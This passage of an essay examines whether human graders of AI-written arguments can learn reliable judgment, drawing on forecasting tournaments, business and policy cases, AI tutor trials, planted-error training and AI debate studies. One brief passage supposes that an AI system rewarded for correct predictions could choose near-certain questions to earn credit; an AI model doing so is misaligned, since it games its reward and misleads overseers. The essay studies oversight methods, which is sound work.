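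The strongest case for experienced judgment comes from fields where experiments give quick results. In *TasteVal*, 24 researchers and a range of AI models had up to 40 hours of computing time to improve the score on an AI research task. They only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while an AI coding assistant did the programming. The best human participants first measured how much the score varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. One of the leading models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

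Fast feedback should teach this kind of habit, because a researcher who celebrates a lucky run will soon see the gain vanish. However, the study had no group of beginners, so it can't show that the habit came from experience. The habit also didn't put people ahead overall. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempt to reach the same score, although the margin of error runs from almost no advantage to more than a fourfold one.

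Quick scores seem to help AI models doing research as well as human researchers. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the two models they tested had to invent their own measures of progress, and they became about half as efficient. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, but most research is closer to this version, because a scientist can seldom measure within minutes how good her idea was.

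Experimental scientists may also have a good sense of when they can predict a result. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) drew 405 questions from recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry and asked other experts to predict the outcomes. The experts were right only about 20% of the time, and AI models scored between 14% and 26%. The experts also rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the outcome.

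The experts knew much better when to trust their own judgment than Kahneman did when he assessed officer candidates. Part of the reason may be that some questions offered a choice of answers while others asked for a number, and anyone can see that the first kind is easier. Since overall accuracy was 20%, the confident predictions, which were right 80% of the time, can have covered at most about a fifth of the questions. A form that makes a grader score every research proposal would mix those few informed judgments with many more guesses. If she could decline to predict, the developer would get fewer grades but could have more confidence in them.

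## Strategy and policy, where outcomes come late and seldom settle the question

A researcher can often try out an idea within weeks, but a government that changes its trade policy may wait a decade for the full effects, and it can't observe what would have happened without the change. Most of the evidence on whether anyone judges such questions well comes from studies of forecasting. Forecasts are only part of a strategy, but unlike most other parts, they eventually turn out right or wrong.

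### What Tetlock found about political experts

The best-known study is Philip Tetlock's, published in 2005. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). According to Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a typical question offered three outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. For example, an economy might grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more. Most of the questions were about events one, three or five years ahead.

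Specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields. They also struggled to beat a simple extrapolation from past frequencies when they predicted changes of leader, changes of policy or economic indicators. Everyone's accuracy fell on questions about the more distant future. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) quotes a later book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, in which they write that the experts approached the level of a dart-throwing chimpanzee "three to five years out".

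Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting among the tasks with almost no valid cues because of Tetlock's study. They argue that if even experts do no better than newspaper readers, the task is "simply impossible". They suggest imagining that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody could say how.

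This conclusion goes further than the results support. When specialists and non-specialists do equally well, both may be guessing, or both may be using cues that any well-informed person can pick up. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) complain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The main study did not show that the experts were no better than chance, and it had no evidence on forecasts beyond five years. It does give a developer good reason not to pay extra for a specialist's opinion about next year's election.

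### Forecasters who stayed ahead

Tetlock's experts had little incentive to do their best, since he had promised them anonymity and there was no prize. From 2011 to 2013, a research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored a real contest. Five research teams forecast the answers to more than 200 questions, on subjects such as oil prices and clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea. The agency scored every forecast with the Brier score:

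(*f* − *x*)²

Here *f* is the probability that the forecaster gave, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Each year it moved the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Some experts the project consulted expected them to fall back towards the average, as they would have if they had merely been lucky, but from one year to the next they did not fall back at all. The project's forecasters also showed about as little overconfidence as weather forecasters do.

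These results fit Kahneman and Klein's conditions well. The questions were precise, the answers came fairly soon, and the scores were indisputable. But the tournament didn't measure how much the feedback helped. Tetlock and colleagues credit about 10% of the project's advantage to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, 10% to training, 10% to working in teams or prediction markets, and 35% to better ways of combining forecasts. The superforecasters may also have stayed ahead partly because they had good teammates.

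Most strategy memos are much harder to score. An author may write that a price cut "might" provoke a rival, and readers can take "might" to mean anything from 10% to 90%. If the rival does nothing, the author can reply that the rival nearly reacted or soon will. Open Philanthropy, a funder, examined old long-range forecasts and found many too imprecise to judge. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if an agency stops collecting the statistic it refers to. A grader can therefore learn from a memo's predictions only if they include dates and probabilities, and if somebody keeps records.

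### A long-range question that specialists answered well

Tetlock had also asked a few people to forecast much further ahead. In 1988 and 1997, he asked them which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked which countries' borders would change. The last outcomes became known in 2022.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the accuracy of these forecasts in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. Their measure is roughly the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the change happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

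| Question | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers, 5 years ahead | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| New nuclear powers, 25 years ahead | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, 5 years ahead | about 0.86 | about 0.86 |
| Border changes, 25 years ahead | about 0.75 | about 0.75 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons made better forecasts on their subject than the others did at every time range, and their lead grew as the forecasts looked further ahead. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the others. Someone who always predicted no change would have scored about 0.08. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage.

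The political scientist Daniel Treisman, commenting on the study, suggests that expertise helps most when causes are regular, but not so regular that everybody can see them. For example, a country needs certain technology to build a nuclear bomb, and its leaders must want one enough to accept sanctions. But borders change for many reasons that differ from place to place, so someone who understands secession in Sri Lanka may know little about it in Canada.

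This study is small, and Tetlock and colleagues list many faults in it. Only 15 of the 47 forecasters counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation, and everyone answered quickly. India, Pakistan and North Korea account for all the correct predictions of a new nuclear power. The specialists also gave Iran an average 52% chance of becoming one within 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues admit that if every country had been as hard to judge as Iran, expertise would have been worth almost nothing.

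Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that long-range political forecasting is always impossible. How the specialists became skilled is unclear, since nobody gets much practice at 25-year forecasts. Perhaps they had learned what a weapons programme requires from past cases and shorter-range events, and those requirements changed slowly enough for the knowledge to stay useful. If so, a grader could learn to judge some distant predictions from feedback on nearer ones, as long as the same causes affect both.

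The accuracy of technology forecasts varies with how far ahead they look and with their subject. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a review in which 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those 11 or more years ahead. A forecast counted as a success if its date was wrong by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so longer forecasts failed more often even though they were allowed larger errors. But among predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000, about 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field.

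### What good forecasters missed about AI

Superforecasters proved their skill mainly on world events. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

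| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Who made it | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd himself | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
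| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd himself | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |

Mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI solved one of those problems in September 2026. A second was settled in November, when Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that as late as the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem that year at 5%.

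One reason may be that superforecasters had learned habits that work better in politics. Most borders stay the same from year to year, so a forecaster who expects little change will usually be right. Todd says he made a similar mistake. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration in AI would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

But these misses are weaker evidence than they seem, because a dozen of them may reflect one mistake. If AI improves faster than someone expected, she will probably be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue at once. The company leaders' success has the same weakness, because they have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress and progress was rapid in this period.

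Other forecasting records are less damning. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that one-year forecasts were mostly close. The median forecast for the top FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual top score was 40.7%. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

A tournament that began in 2022 compared superforecasters with specialists. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that the superforecasters underestimated it more.

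People who forecast AI well can have the opposite weakness. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Its technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, but most of its predictions about politics and culture did not. This is only one forecaster's record, but it is what we would expect if expertise is fractionated. A developer who needs someone to grade advice on AI policy should probably look for separate track records on the technology and on the politics.

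Few track records exist for the most distant questions. Participants in the 2022 tournament also forecast threats to human survival, and the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's view, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

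*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes one of the few checks on specialists' longer-range forecasts of danger. Futurists and biosecurity experts had estimated the chances that various groups would carry out a biological attack between 2013 and 2022. The higher estimates add up to 5.4 expected attacks, but apparently only one took place. If those estimates were right and the attacks were independent, the chance of seeing so few would be only about 3%. The paper takes this as slight evidence for trusting the less alarmed superforecasters. The evidence is very slight, because the number of small attacks is a poor guide to whether a catastrophe is likely.

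### Why a career in business teaches less than it seems to

A chief executive may decide on only a few large acquisitions in her career. She can see whether profits rose after each one, but not whether they would have risen anyway. If she turns a deal down, she may never find out what it would have earned.

Luck makes such a short record hard to interpret. If 1,000 executives each make five large gambles, each with a 50% chance of success, about 31 of them will win all five. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman said that some leaders earn a reputation for great success by taking chances that reasonable people wouldn't take. In hindsight, they and everyone else come to believe that their instincts are wise. He and Klein also agreed that companies tend to promote people who are good at sounding confident. A developer who recruits successful executives as graders will therefore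 get some skilled judges and some confident gamblers, and may not be able to tell them apart by their CVs.

Klein and Kahneman differed on how much weight to give an executive's intuition about entering markets, buying companies or investing in research. Klein said that none of these is a high-validity environment, but that they have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions, provided they then examine them deliberately. Kahneman was warier of intuition about problems that are nearly unique. He said an executive may feel strongly that a product has promise and never consider that a rival could already be ahead with the same product.

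They also disagreed about checklists, which are much like the rubrics AI companies use. Klein thinks checklists suit repetitive tasks such as preparing an aircraft for take-off. In a complex situation, a checklist can specify what to do if a condition holds, but it takes expertise to tell whether it does. Kahneman replied that checklists are needed most in uncertain situations, because they may keep people from becoming overconfident. He would include questions about process, such as where each number comes from, and whether several sources support a claim or one source has been repeated in different forms.

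A grader can answer Kahneman's questions without knowing how the strategy will turn out. But Kahneman doesn't claim that the questions prevent mistakes, and an honest, well-sourced plan can still be bad. Klein's objection applies to criteria such as "takes adequate account of competitors", because the grader would need to know the industry to judge what is adequate.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* grades AI answers against rubrics instead of outcomes. Its 615 questions come from 238 business-school cases, and the rubrics come from the solutions written for instructors. Some questions have a numerical answer, but more than half are subjective, such as whether a hospital should promote an excellent doctor who doesn't fit its collaborative culture. For these, the answer key is a teacher's opinion. About 40% of all the questions are about fictional firms, so there is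 no real outcome to check the teacher's advice against.

The benchmark's results also depend heavily on how strict the scoring is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 88.4% of the available credit but met every criterion on only 49.6% of the questions. The three annotators whose scores for one case ranged from 0% to 100% had each written their own rubric. People who disagree about a strategy may simply think that different things matter, so they may not be able to settle the disagreement by looking for a faulty line, as they could with a proof. Most business cases also offer no later event that would show who was right.

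### The dispute over intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies have long graded reasoning before anyone knows the outcome. In the United States, a directive called ICD 203 requires analysts to describe in their reports how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternatives. A reviewer can check most of this as soon as the report arrives, so the practice is rather like process supervision.

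The directive also calls for accurate judgments, but the reviewer of a new report can't know whether its judgments are accurate. A high grade mainly shows that the analyst has been open about her evidence and her doubts. To find out whether well-graded reports are more often right, someone would have to compare many grades with later events.

There is some disagreement about whether intelligence analysts can become reliable judges. Shanteau put them among the experts who perform poorly. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) list intelligence analysis among the fields that "arguably" contain important tasks meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Most of these researchers work at Forum AI, which builds automated judges from experts' reasoning, so they have a stake in the answer.

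The two views differ less than they appear to. Goldfarb and colleagues claim only that some tasks may qualify, and they accept that expertise breaks down in long-range political prediction. Kahneman and Klein think intelligence analysts may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, but that feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". For example, an analyst can check a prediction about a convoy's route the next day, but may retire before anyone knows whether a regime will survive the decade as predicted.

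However, Goldfarb and colleagues give no evidence on which of an analyst's tasks qualify. They tested news reporting by AI systems. Agreement between two experts, corrected for chance, was 0.83 and 0.69 on the quality of sources and 0.72 on neutrality. These respectable scores show that people can apply the same standards to news, but not that anyone can predict what a foreign government will do. Goldfarb and colleagues say they look for experts whose conclusions other people regularly challenge. Such challenges probably make people argue more carefully, but they are still opinions, and an analyst who wins the argument may be wrong about the country.

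### When researchers have measured the result

Randomised trials give some policies a proper test. The people who don't receive a programme show roughly what would have happened without it, which an executive never sees. Results from three trials of AI tutors came out in 2026.

| Trial | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* | Eight weeks of teacher-led use in Sierra Leone | Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
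| Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away* | 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Small gains, much like those from the same software without an AI tutor |
| Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | Courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

The first result would move an average pupil up to about the 60th percentile, and the last would move an average student down to about the 36th. Suppose a grader had approved a proposal to give students an AI tutor. She would have concluded that her judgment was good if the students were in Sierra Leone and bad if they were at the American university, although the two proposals might have read almost identically.

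A grader also can't easily tell why the results differ. The trials varied in the students' ages, the country, the software, the teachers' role and how researchers measured learning, and with only three trials, almost any of these could be the explanation. In Sierra Leone, teachers led the sessions, and the stronger students gained most. In Tennessee, students seldom used the tutor. The grader might reasonably guess from only these two cases that proposals should explain how teachers will get students to use the tutor, but this doesn't explain why students at the university did worse.

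She could still have learned something more specific from the Tennessee trial. If the proposal had predicted that most pupils would use the tutor every week, a few months of usage records would have shown that the prediction was wrong, whatever happened to the scores.

### Which parts of a policy argument a grader can learn to judge

A proposal to give a city's schools an AI tutor contains several kinds of claim, and the feedback on them differs greatly.

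| Part of the argument | Example | What could show a grader that she was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | A trial found a gain of 0.26 standard deviations | Reading the trial |
| Arithmetic | The tutor will cost $2 million a year | Redoing the sum |
| Base rates | Few school technology programmes raise scores by this much | A count of past programmes |
| Short-range predictions | Most pupils will use the tutor weekly by spring | Usage records, after some months |
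| Effects | Scores will rise more than they would have without it | A comparison with similar schools, after a year or more |
| Distant results | Pupils will earn more as adults | Decades of data, with many other causes at work |
| Priorities | Higher scores are worth less time with teachers | Nothing, since people can agree on all the facts and still disagree |

A grader can get good at the first two rows with ordinary training. Some mistakes about probability also belong there. If a memo puts the risk of a nuclear war at 1% a year, and treats each year as independent, the risk over a century is:

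1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

People often underestimate how quickly such risks add up. A grader can spot the error in a memo that puts the risk at 1% for the whole century without knowing anything about nuclear strategy.

Base rates are easy to look up, but choosing one takes some judgment. Of the 21 candidates that Tetlock asked about in 1988, three (14%) became declared nuclear powers within 25 years. Among all the world's roughly 200 countries, the figure would be about 1.5%. Neither figure is wrong, but a memo writer could make a threat look large or small by choosing one or the other. A grader has to decide whether the country in question is more like Pakistan or Iceland.

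People have most clearly learned from scores in making short-range predictions, and a developer may no longer need human graders for these. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes the latest contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus. A team of ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best AI forecasters, but the margin could easily be due to chance.

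Policy-makers mostly need to know what effects their choices would have. If they hear that Iran has a 30% chance of testing a nuclear weapon, they will want to know how lifting sanctions or threatening an attack would change that figure. The government will choose one course, so nobody will see what the other would have done. Even a record of what followed each choice can mislead. In Alexander's example, voters turn to the opposition because the economy is already weak, so opposition victories tend to precede bad years that the opposition did not cause.

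Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute have found one setting where they can compare the outcomes of a decision and its alternative. In a computer strategy game, they can reload a saved game, change a single decision and play on. This may show whether AI forecasters can tell causes from coincidences. It is less clear that getting good at predicting the game would make someone any better at judging sanctions.

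Even a correct long-range forecast may not show which policy to choose. In 1919, John Maynard Keynes warned that the peace terms imposed on Germany would have terrible consequences, and many people now regard him as far-sighted. But Tetlock and colleagues suggest that many critics of the treaty may later have argued for appeasing Hitler. A grader who trusted those critics because events had supported their view of the treaty could then have made the much worse mistake of supporting appeasement.

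## Ways to give graders the feedback they lack

A company can't find out sooner whether a thirty-year forecast was right, but it can give its graders other kinds of practice. Practice gives graders what Kahneman and Klein call an opportunity to learn, but it doesn't provide validity, which is a stable relationship between the cues graders can see and the eventual outcomes.

### Planting errors

Airport security officers almost never see a bomb, so their work gives them little chance to learn whether they would spot one. Many airports use software that adds X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of a few passengers' bags. The officer finds out at once whether she spotted the added item. As Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), this gives officers frequent feedback that real threats are too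 rare to provide.

Planting threats also helps simply by making them less rare, because people tend to miss things they seldom encounter. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in only about a tenth of the displays. In one experiment, students found 68.7% of the targets. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a target, students found 74.4% of the targets in the ordinary displays.

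Students who learned the right answers on the extra displays did not gain reliably more than those who didn't. Becker and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from students expecting targets more often, although they still recommend giving feedback. They also cite research in which officers detected more threats at airports that used planted images than at airports that didn't.

At one European airport, security officers who caught more planted X-ray images were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that people tried to carry through in covert tests. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) analysed four years of data from the airport, with 1.2 million planted images and 1,194 covert tests. Officers caught about 80% of the real items and a higher share of the planted ones. Their scores on planted images rose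 over the four years, possibly in part because they were getting to know the images. Buser recommends replacing some of the images regularly, for example 10% a year.

A company could plant errors in AI-written arguments in much the same way. An editor would take an argument that specialists had checked and spoil one step. She might replace a citation with one to a real paper that doesn't support the claim, or delete the hardest part of a proof and write that it follows from standard arguments. The grader would score the argument along with her ordinary work, and the software would then show her the change. OpenAI's check questions for PRM800K were similar, except that the AI system had made the mistakes itself. Planting errors should become more useful as AI systems improve, because serious mistakes will be rarer and graders may stop expecting them.

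Scoring graders reliably on planted errors would take a lot of grading, though. Buser found that an officer's score became reasonably reliable after about 100 planted images. If graders needed the same number of planted errors, and 3% of the arguments contained one, each grader would have to grade about 3,300 arguments. At half an hour each, that would take most of a working year. Planting errors in 10% of arguments would cut the time to 500 hours.

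The company would also have to count false alarms, since a grader who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It could do this by including arguments known to be sound. A proof checker can certify such arguments in mathematics, but a policy argument that specialists have approved may still contain a mistake, and a grader who found it would be told she was wrong.

Planted errors may also look different from natural ones. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 officers rated 600 planted images and judged 34% unrealistic in some way. Some bombs seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and some guns lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put one. A later paper by the same researchers, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), found that threats at an odd angle to the rest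 of the bag were easier to spot. The researchers estimate that without this flaw, officers at the airport would have missed 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%.

That is a small difference, but an edited argument could be easier to spot. If the editor changes a cost estimate in step 2, it may contradict a total in step 6, and a grader could learn to look for such signs of editing. More fundamentally, editors can plant only the kinds of error that somebody already recognises. In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared among the planted targets. Skill may carry over better between kinds of error in arguments, which are much richer than displays of letters. But practice at spotting false citations may do little for a grader who overlooks shared assumptions, and it can't teach her whether plans of a certain kind succeed.

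### Past decisions with the results hidden

A grader can get feedback from old decisions, because their outcomes are already known. A company could give her a proposal from ten years ago, ask her to grade it, and then tell her what happened. At half an hour a case, she could work through 768 old decisions in about ten weeks, instead of waiting 38 years for as many new outcomes.

Wen and colleagues did something similar when they had specialists predict the results of AI experiments, though to test them rather than train them. They asked the specialists whether they had already read about the methods, and dropped three of 225 answers because the specialist knew both methods. It is harder to hide outcomes from a grader of business plans, because she will recognise any famous product launch even with the names removed.

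Hindsight can also affect how someone describes a case. Someone who knows that a company failed because a supplier went bankrupt will probably mention the supplier when she summarises the plan. Wen and colleagues faced a similar problem because a paper usually describes its own new method at length and the older methods it beat only briefly. They therefore took the description of each older method from the paper that introduced it, and told the AI model that wrote the summaries to leave out the results. A company could likewise write its cases using only documents written before the decision.

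They also tested whether reputation swayed their trained model by adding the names of famous AI labs to the descriptions of losing methods. The names had little effect on its judgments. The same test would be easy to run on human graders.

The choice of cases can also mislead a grader. Suppose a feature appears in 60% of successful plans and 30% of failed ones, and the company builds a library with equal numbers of each. In the library, 67% of plans with the feature succeeded. If only 10% of real plans succeed, the figure for real plans with the feature is 18%. The grader would learn correctly that the feature is a good sign, but she would trust it far too much. Including every plan that a firm approved in a given year would avoid this, though it would still leave out the plans that the firm rejected.

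Finally, people wrote the old proposals, so a grader may learn from them to rely on signs of care that mean less in AI-written text. To have AI write new proposals for the old decisions, the company would need a model whose training data ended before the results were known. A current system's training data probably includes those results.

### Short-range predictions within a long argument

Suppose an AI-written memo recommends that a city charge drivers to enter its centre, because cleaner air will reduce childhood asthma over the next fifteen years. Nobody can score that claim soon, but the argument also depends on events that should happen earlier. Before the charge begins, someone other than the memo's author could turn these into dated questions, and the grader could give a probability for each. Once the outcomes are known, her forecasts could be scored with the Brier score, which is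 used in forecasting tournaments.

| Prediction | Her probability | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charge begins on the planned date | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Traffic entering the centre falls by at least 10% within three months | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Buses in the centre run at least 5% faster within three months | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| The charge raises at least $20 million within six months | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |

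Her average is 0.175, which is better than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50% every time. She has also learned that traffic can fall without buses speeding up. If she graded 50 such memos a year, she would get 200 scores instead of waiting fifteen years for 50, although predictions from the same memo tend to succeed or fail together.

This would supply prompt, clear feedback on real events. The evidence that it would improve grading is indirect, because forecasting tournaments didn't test whether people became better judges of arguments. It would help with distant claims only where the same causes apply. A grader would learn little from traffic counts, for example, about how much exhaust fumes contribute to asthma.

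If the city rejects the charge, three of the four questions have no answer, so she would again learn only about the proposals that somebody adopted. The AI system shouldn't choose the questions either. If it earned credit for correct predictions, it could learn to predict things that were almost certain to happen.

### Paying graders to catch one another's mistakes

Money can make people check more carefully. Wen and colleagues offered bonuses to the 16 students who checked their test pairs against the published papers. A student earned $5 for each pair, but if another student found a mistake in her work, she lost $3 to that student. Each of the four rounds used new checkers and 400 randomly chosen pairs, and the share of pairs with a mistake fell from 11% to 2.5%.

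Some of that fall came from correcting the mistakes. If each round drew at random from the same pool of about 1,600 pairs, correcting only the pairs that came up would have brought the error rate down to about 4.6% by the fourth round. The students may also have fixed similar mistakes elsewhere or become more careful, or the later checkers may have caught a smaller share of the mistakes. Without a group that worked for flat pay, nobody can tell how much the bonuses contributed.

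The task also had answers that could be looked up. The most common mistake was getting the direction of a measure wrong. For example, a high attack success rate is a good result in a paper that proposes an attack and a bad one in a paper that proposes a defence. A student who challenged such a label could point to the page that showed the right answer.

Two graders who disagree about a strategy memo have no such page. Somebody would have to rule on who was right, and the graders would earn money by predicting that person's opinion. The domineering rater at GlobalLogic would also have had a financial reason to bully his colleagues. The scheme gives graders quick feedback and a reason to be careful, but whether the feedback is correct depends on the task.

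The incentive to check also weakens as the work improves. A checker can expect to earn 33 cents in bonuses per pair when 11% of pairs contain a mistake, but less than 8 cents when 2.5% do. A company could keep the expected bonus up by planting errors for checkers to find.

### Written standards and AI judges

Goldfarb and colleagues at Forum AI have made the most developed attempt to spread expert judgment. They interview senior practitioners about particular AI responses, asking what the practitioners noticed, what they compared the response with, and what would have changed their minds. The technique, adapted from Klein's work, resembles the way researchers got the neonatal nurses to describe their cues. A small team then turns the interviews into written standards with rating scales.

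Other experts then apply the standards independently to a set of responses. A senior expert settles their disagreements, and the team rewrites any standard that keeps causing disagreement. Once the standards are final, engineers adjust an AI judge until it reproduces the experts' labels, then test it on responses they had set aside.

| What the experts and the AI judge assessed in AI news answers | Agreement between two experts (Krippendorff's alpha) | AI judge's match to the experts' settled labels (F1) |
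|---|---|---|
| What type of source a citation is | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |

Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, and both equal 1 when agreement is perfect. The columns use different scales, so the table doesn't show that the judge agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other.

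The judge did much worse on whole answers. When it combined its verdicts on individual citations into a sourcing score for each answer, those scores had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores. For two AI judges that had worked out their own criteria, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.16, so the experts' standards did help. But training usually depends on which whole answer scores higher, and the judge would often have disagreed with the experts about that.

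A judge like this could give a human grader instant feedback on every item, and the written standards should make graders more consistent, but neither gives her outcomes to check her grades against. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus isn't the same as objective truth, and that a different panel might have set different targets. They choose experts partly through exercises that test how thorough and disciplined a candidate's reasoning is, rather than whether her answers match theirs. This avoids selecting for conformity but doesn't select for accuracy.

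They also argue that AI companies can't credibly grade their own products and need independent evaluators. That may be true, but Forum AI has a commercial interest in the argument and in the results. A stronger test would compare the standards with later events, for example by counting how often claims from each type of source needed correction.

### AI help for graders

AI systems can also help people while they grade. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites studies in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critiques sometimes described problems that didn't exist. In another approach, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them.

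Three recent studies tested whether such help makes people more accurate, using questions whose answers the researchers knew. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check sentences written by Google's Gemini and reported results for the 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker was least confident.

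| Study | Kind of help | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate between two AI systems | From 41.3% to 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One AI adviser arguing for one answer | From 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | Up 6.9 points |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | One AI adviser | Down 1.3 points |
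| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotations from sources | 73.3%, against 69.3% without help |
| Jain and colleagues | Arguments for both verdicts, shown side by side | No gain |

Debate seems to help more than a single adviser, presumably because each side has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. But even after a debate, people in the first study, who chose between two statements, did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Jain and colleagues suggest that their version of debate failed partly because it gave people twice as much to read as any other kind of help, and many may have ignored it.

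Their study is the clearest example of how help can go wrong. When people saw the fact-checker's verdict and reasoning, they did better where the verdict was right and worse where it was wrong, so they gained little overall. When they saw only the evidence it had found, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences it had judged correctly and didn't fall on the others. A grader who sees a source can still draw her own conclusion from it.

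Dividing the work gave the best results. The fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of all the sentences. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people with access to its evidence judged the ones it was unsure about by majority vote. To measure accuracy, the researchers needed trusted answers, which came from other, more careful human raters. They expect such answers to become harder to collect as AI systems improve.

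Helping people while they grade may not teach them to grade better. Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate on one question improved people's answers to another question on the same subject, and found no clear effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people did arithmetic and reading tasks with an AI assistant for 10 to 15 minutes. After losing the assistant, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had one.

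Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news items were real or fake. Talking to an AI system about an item raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points. Right after these conversations, they judged new items alone, and their accuracy on these was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than at the start. Their accuracy before each session's conversations fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance. Everyone in the study used the AI system, so boredom or fatigue may explain some of the decline, but there was no sign that people had learned to spot fake news.

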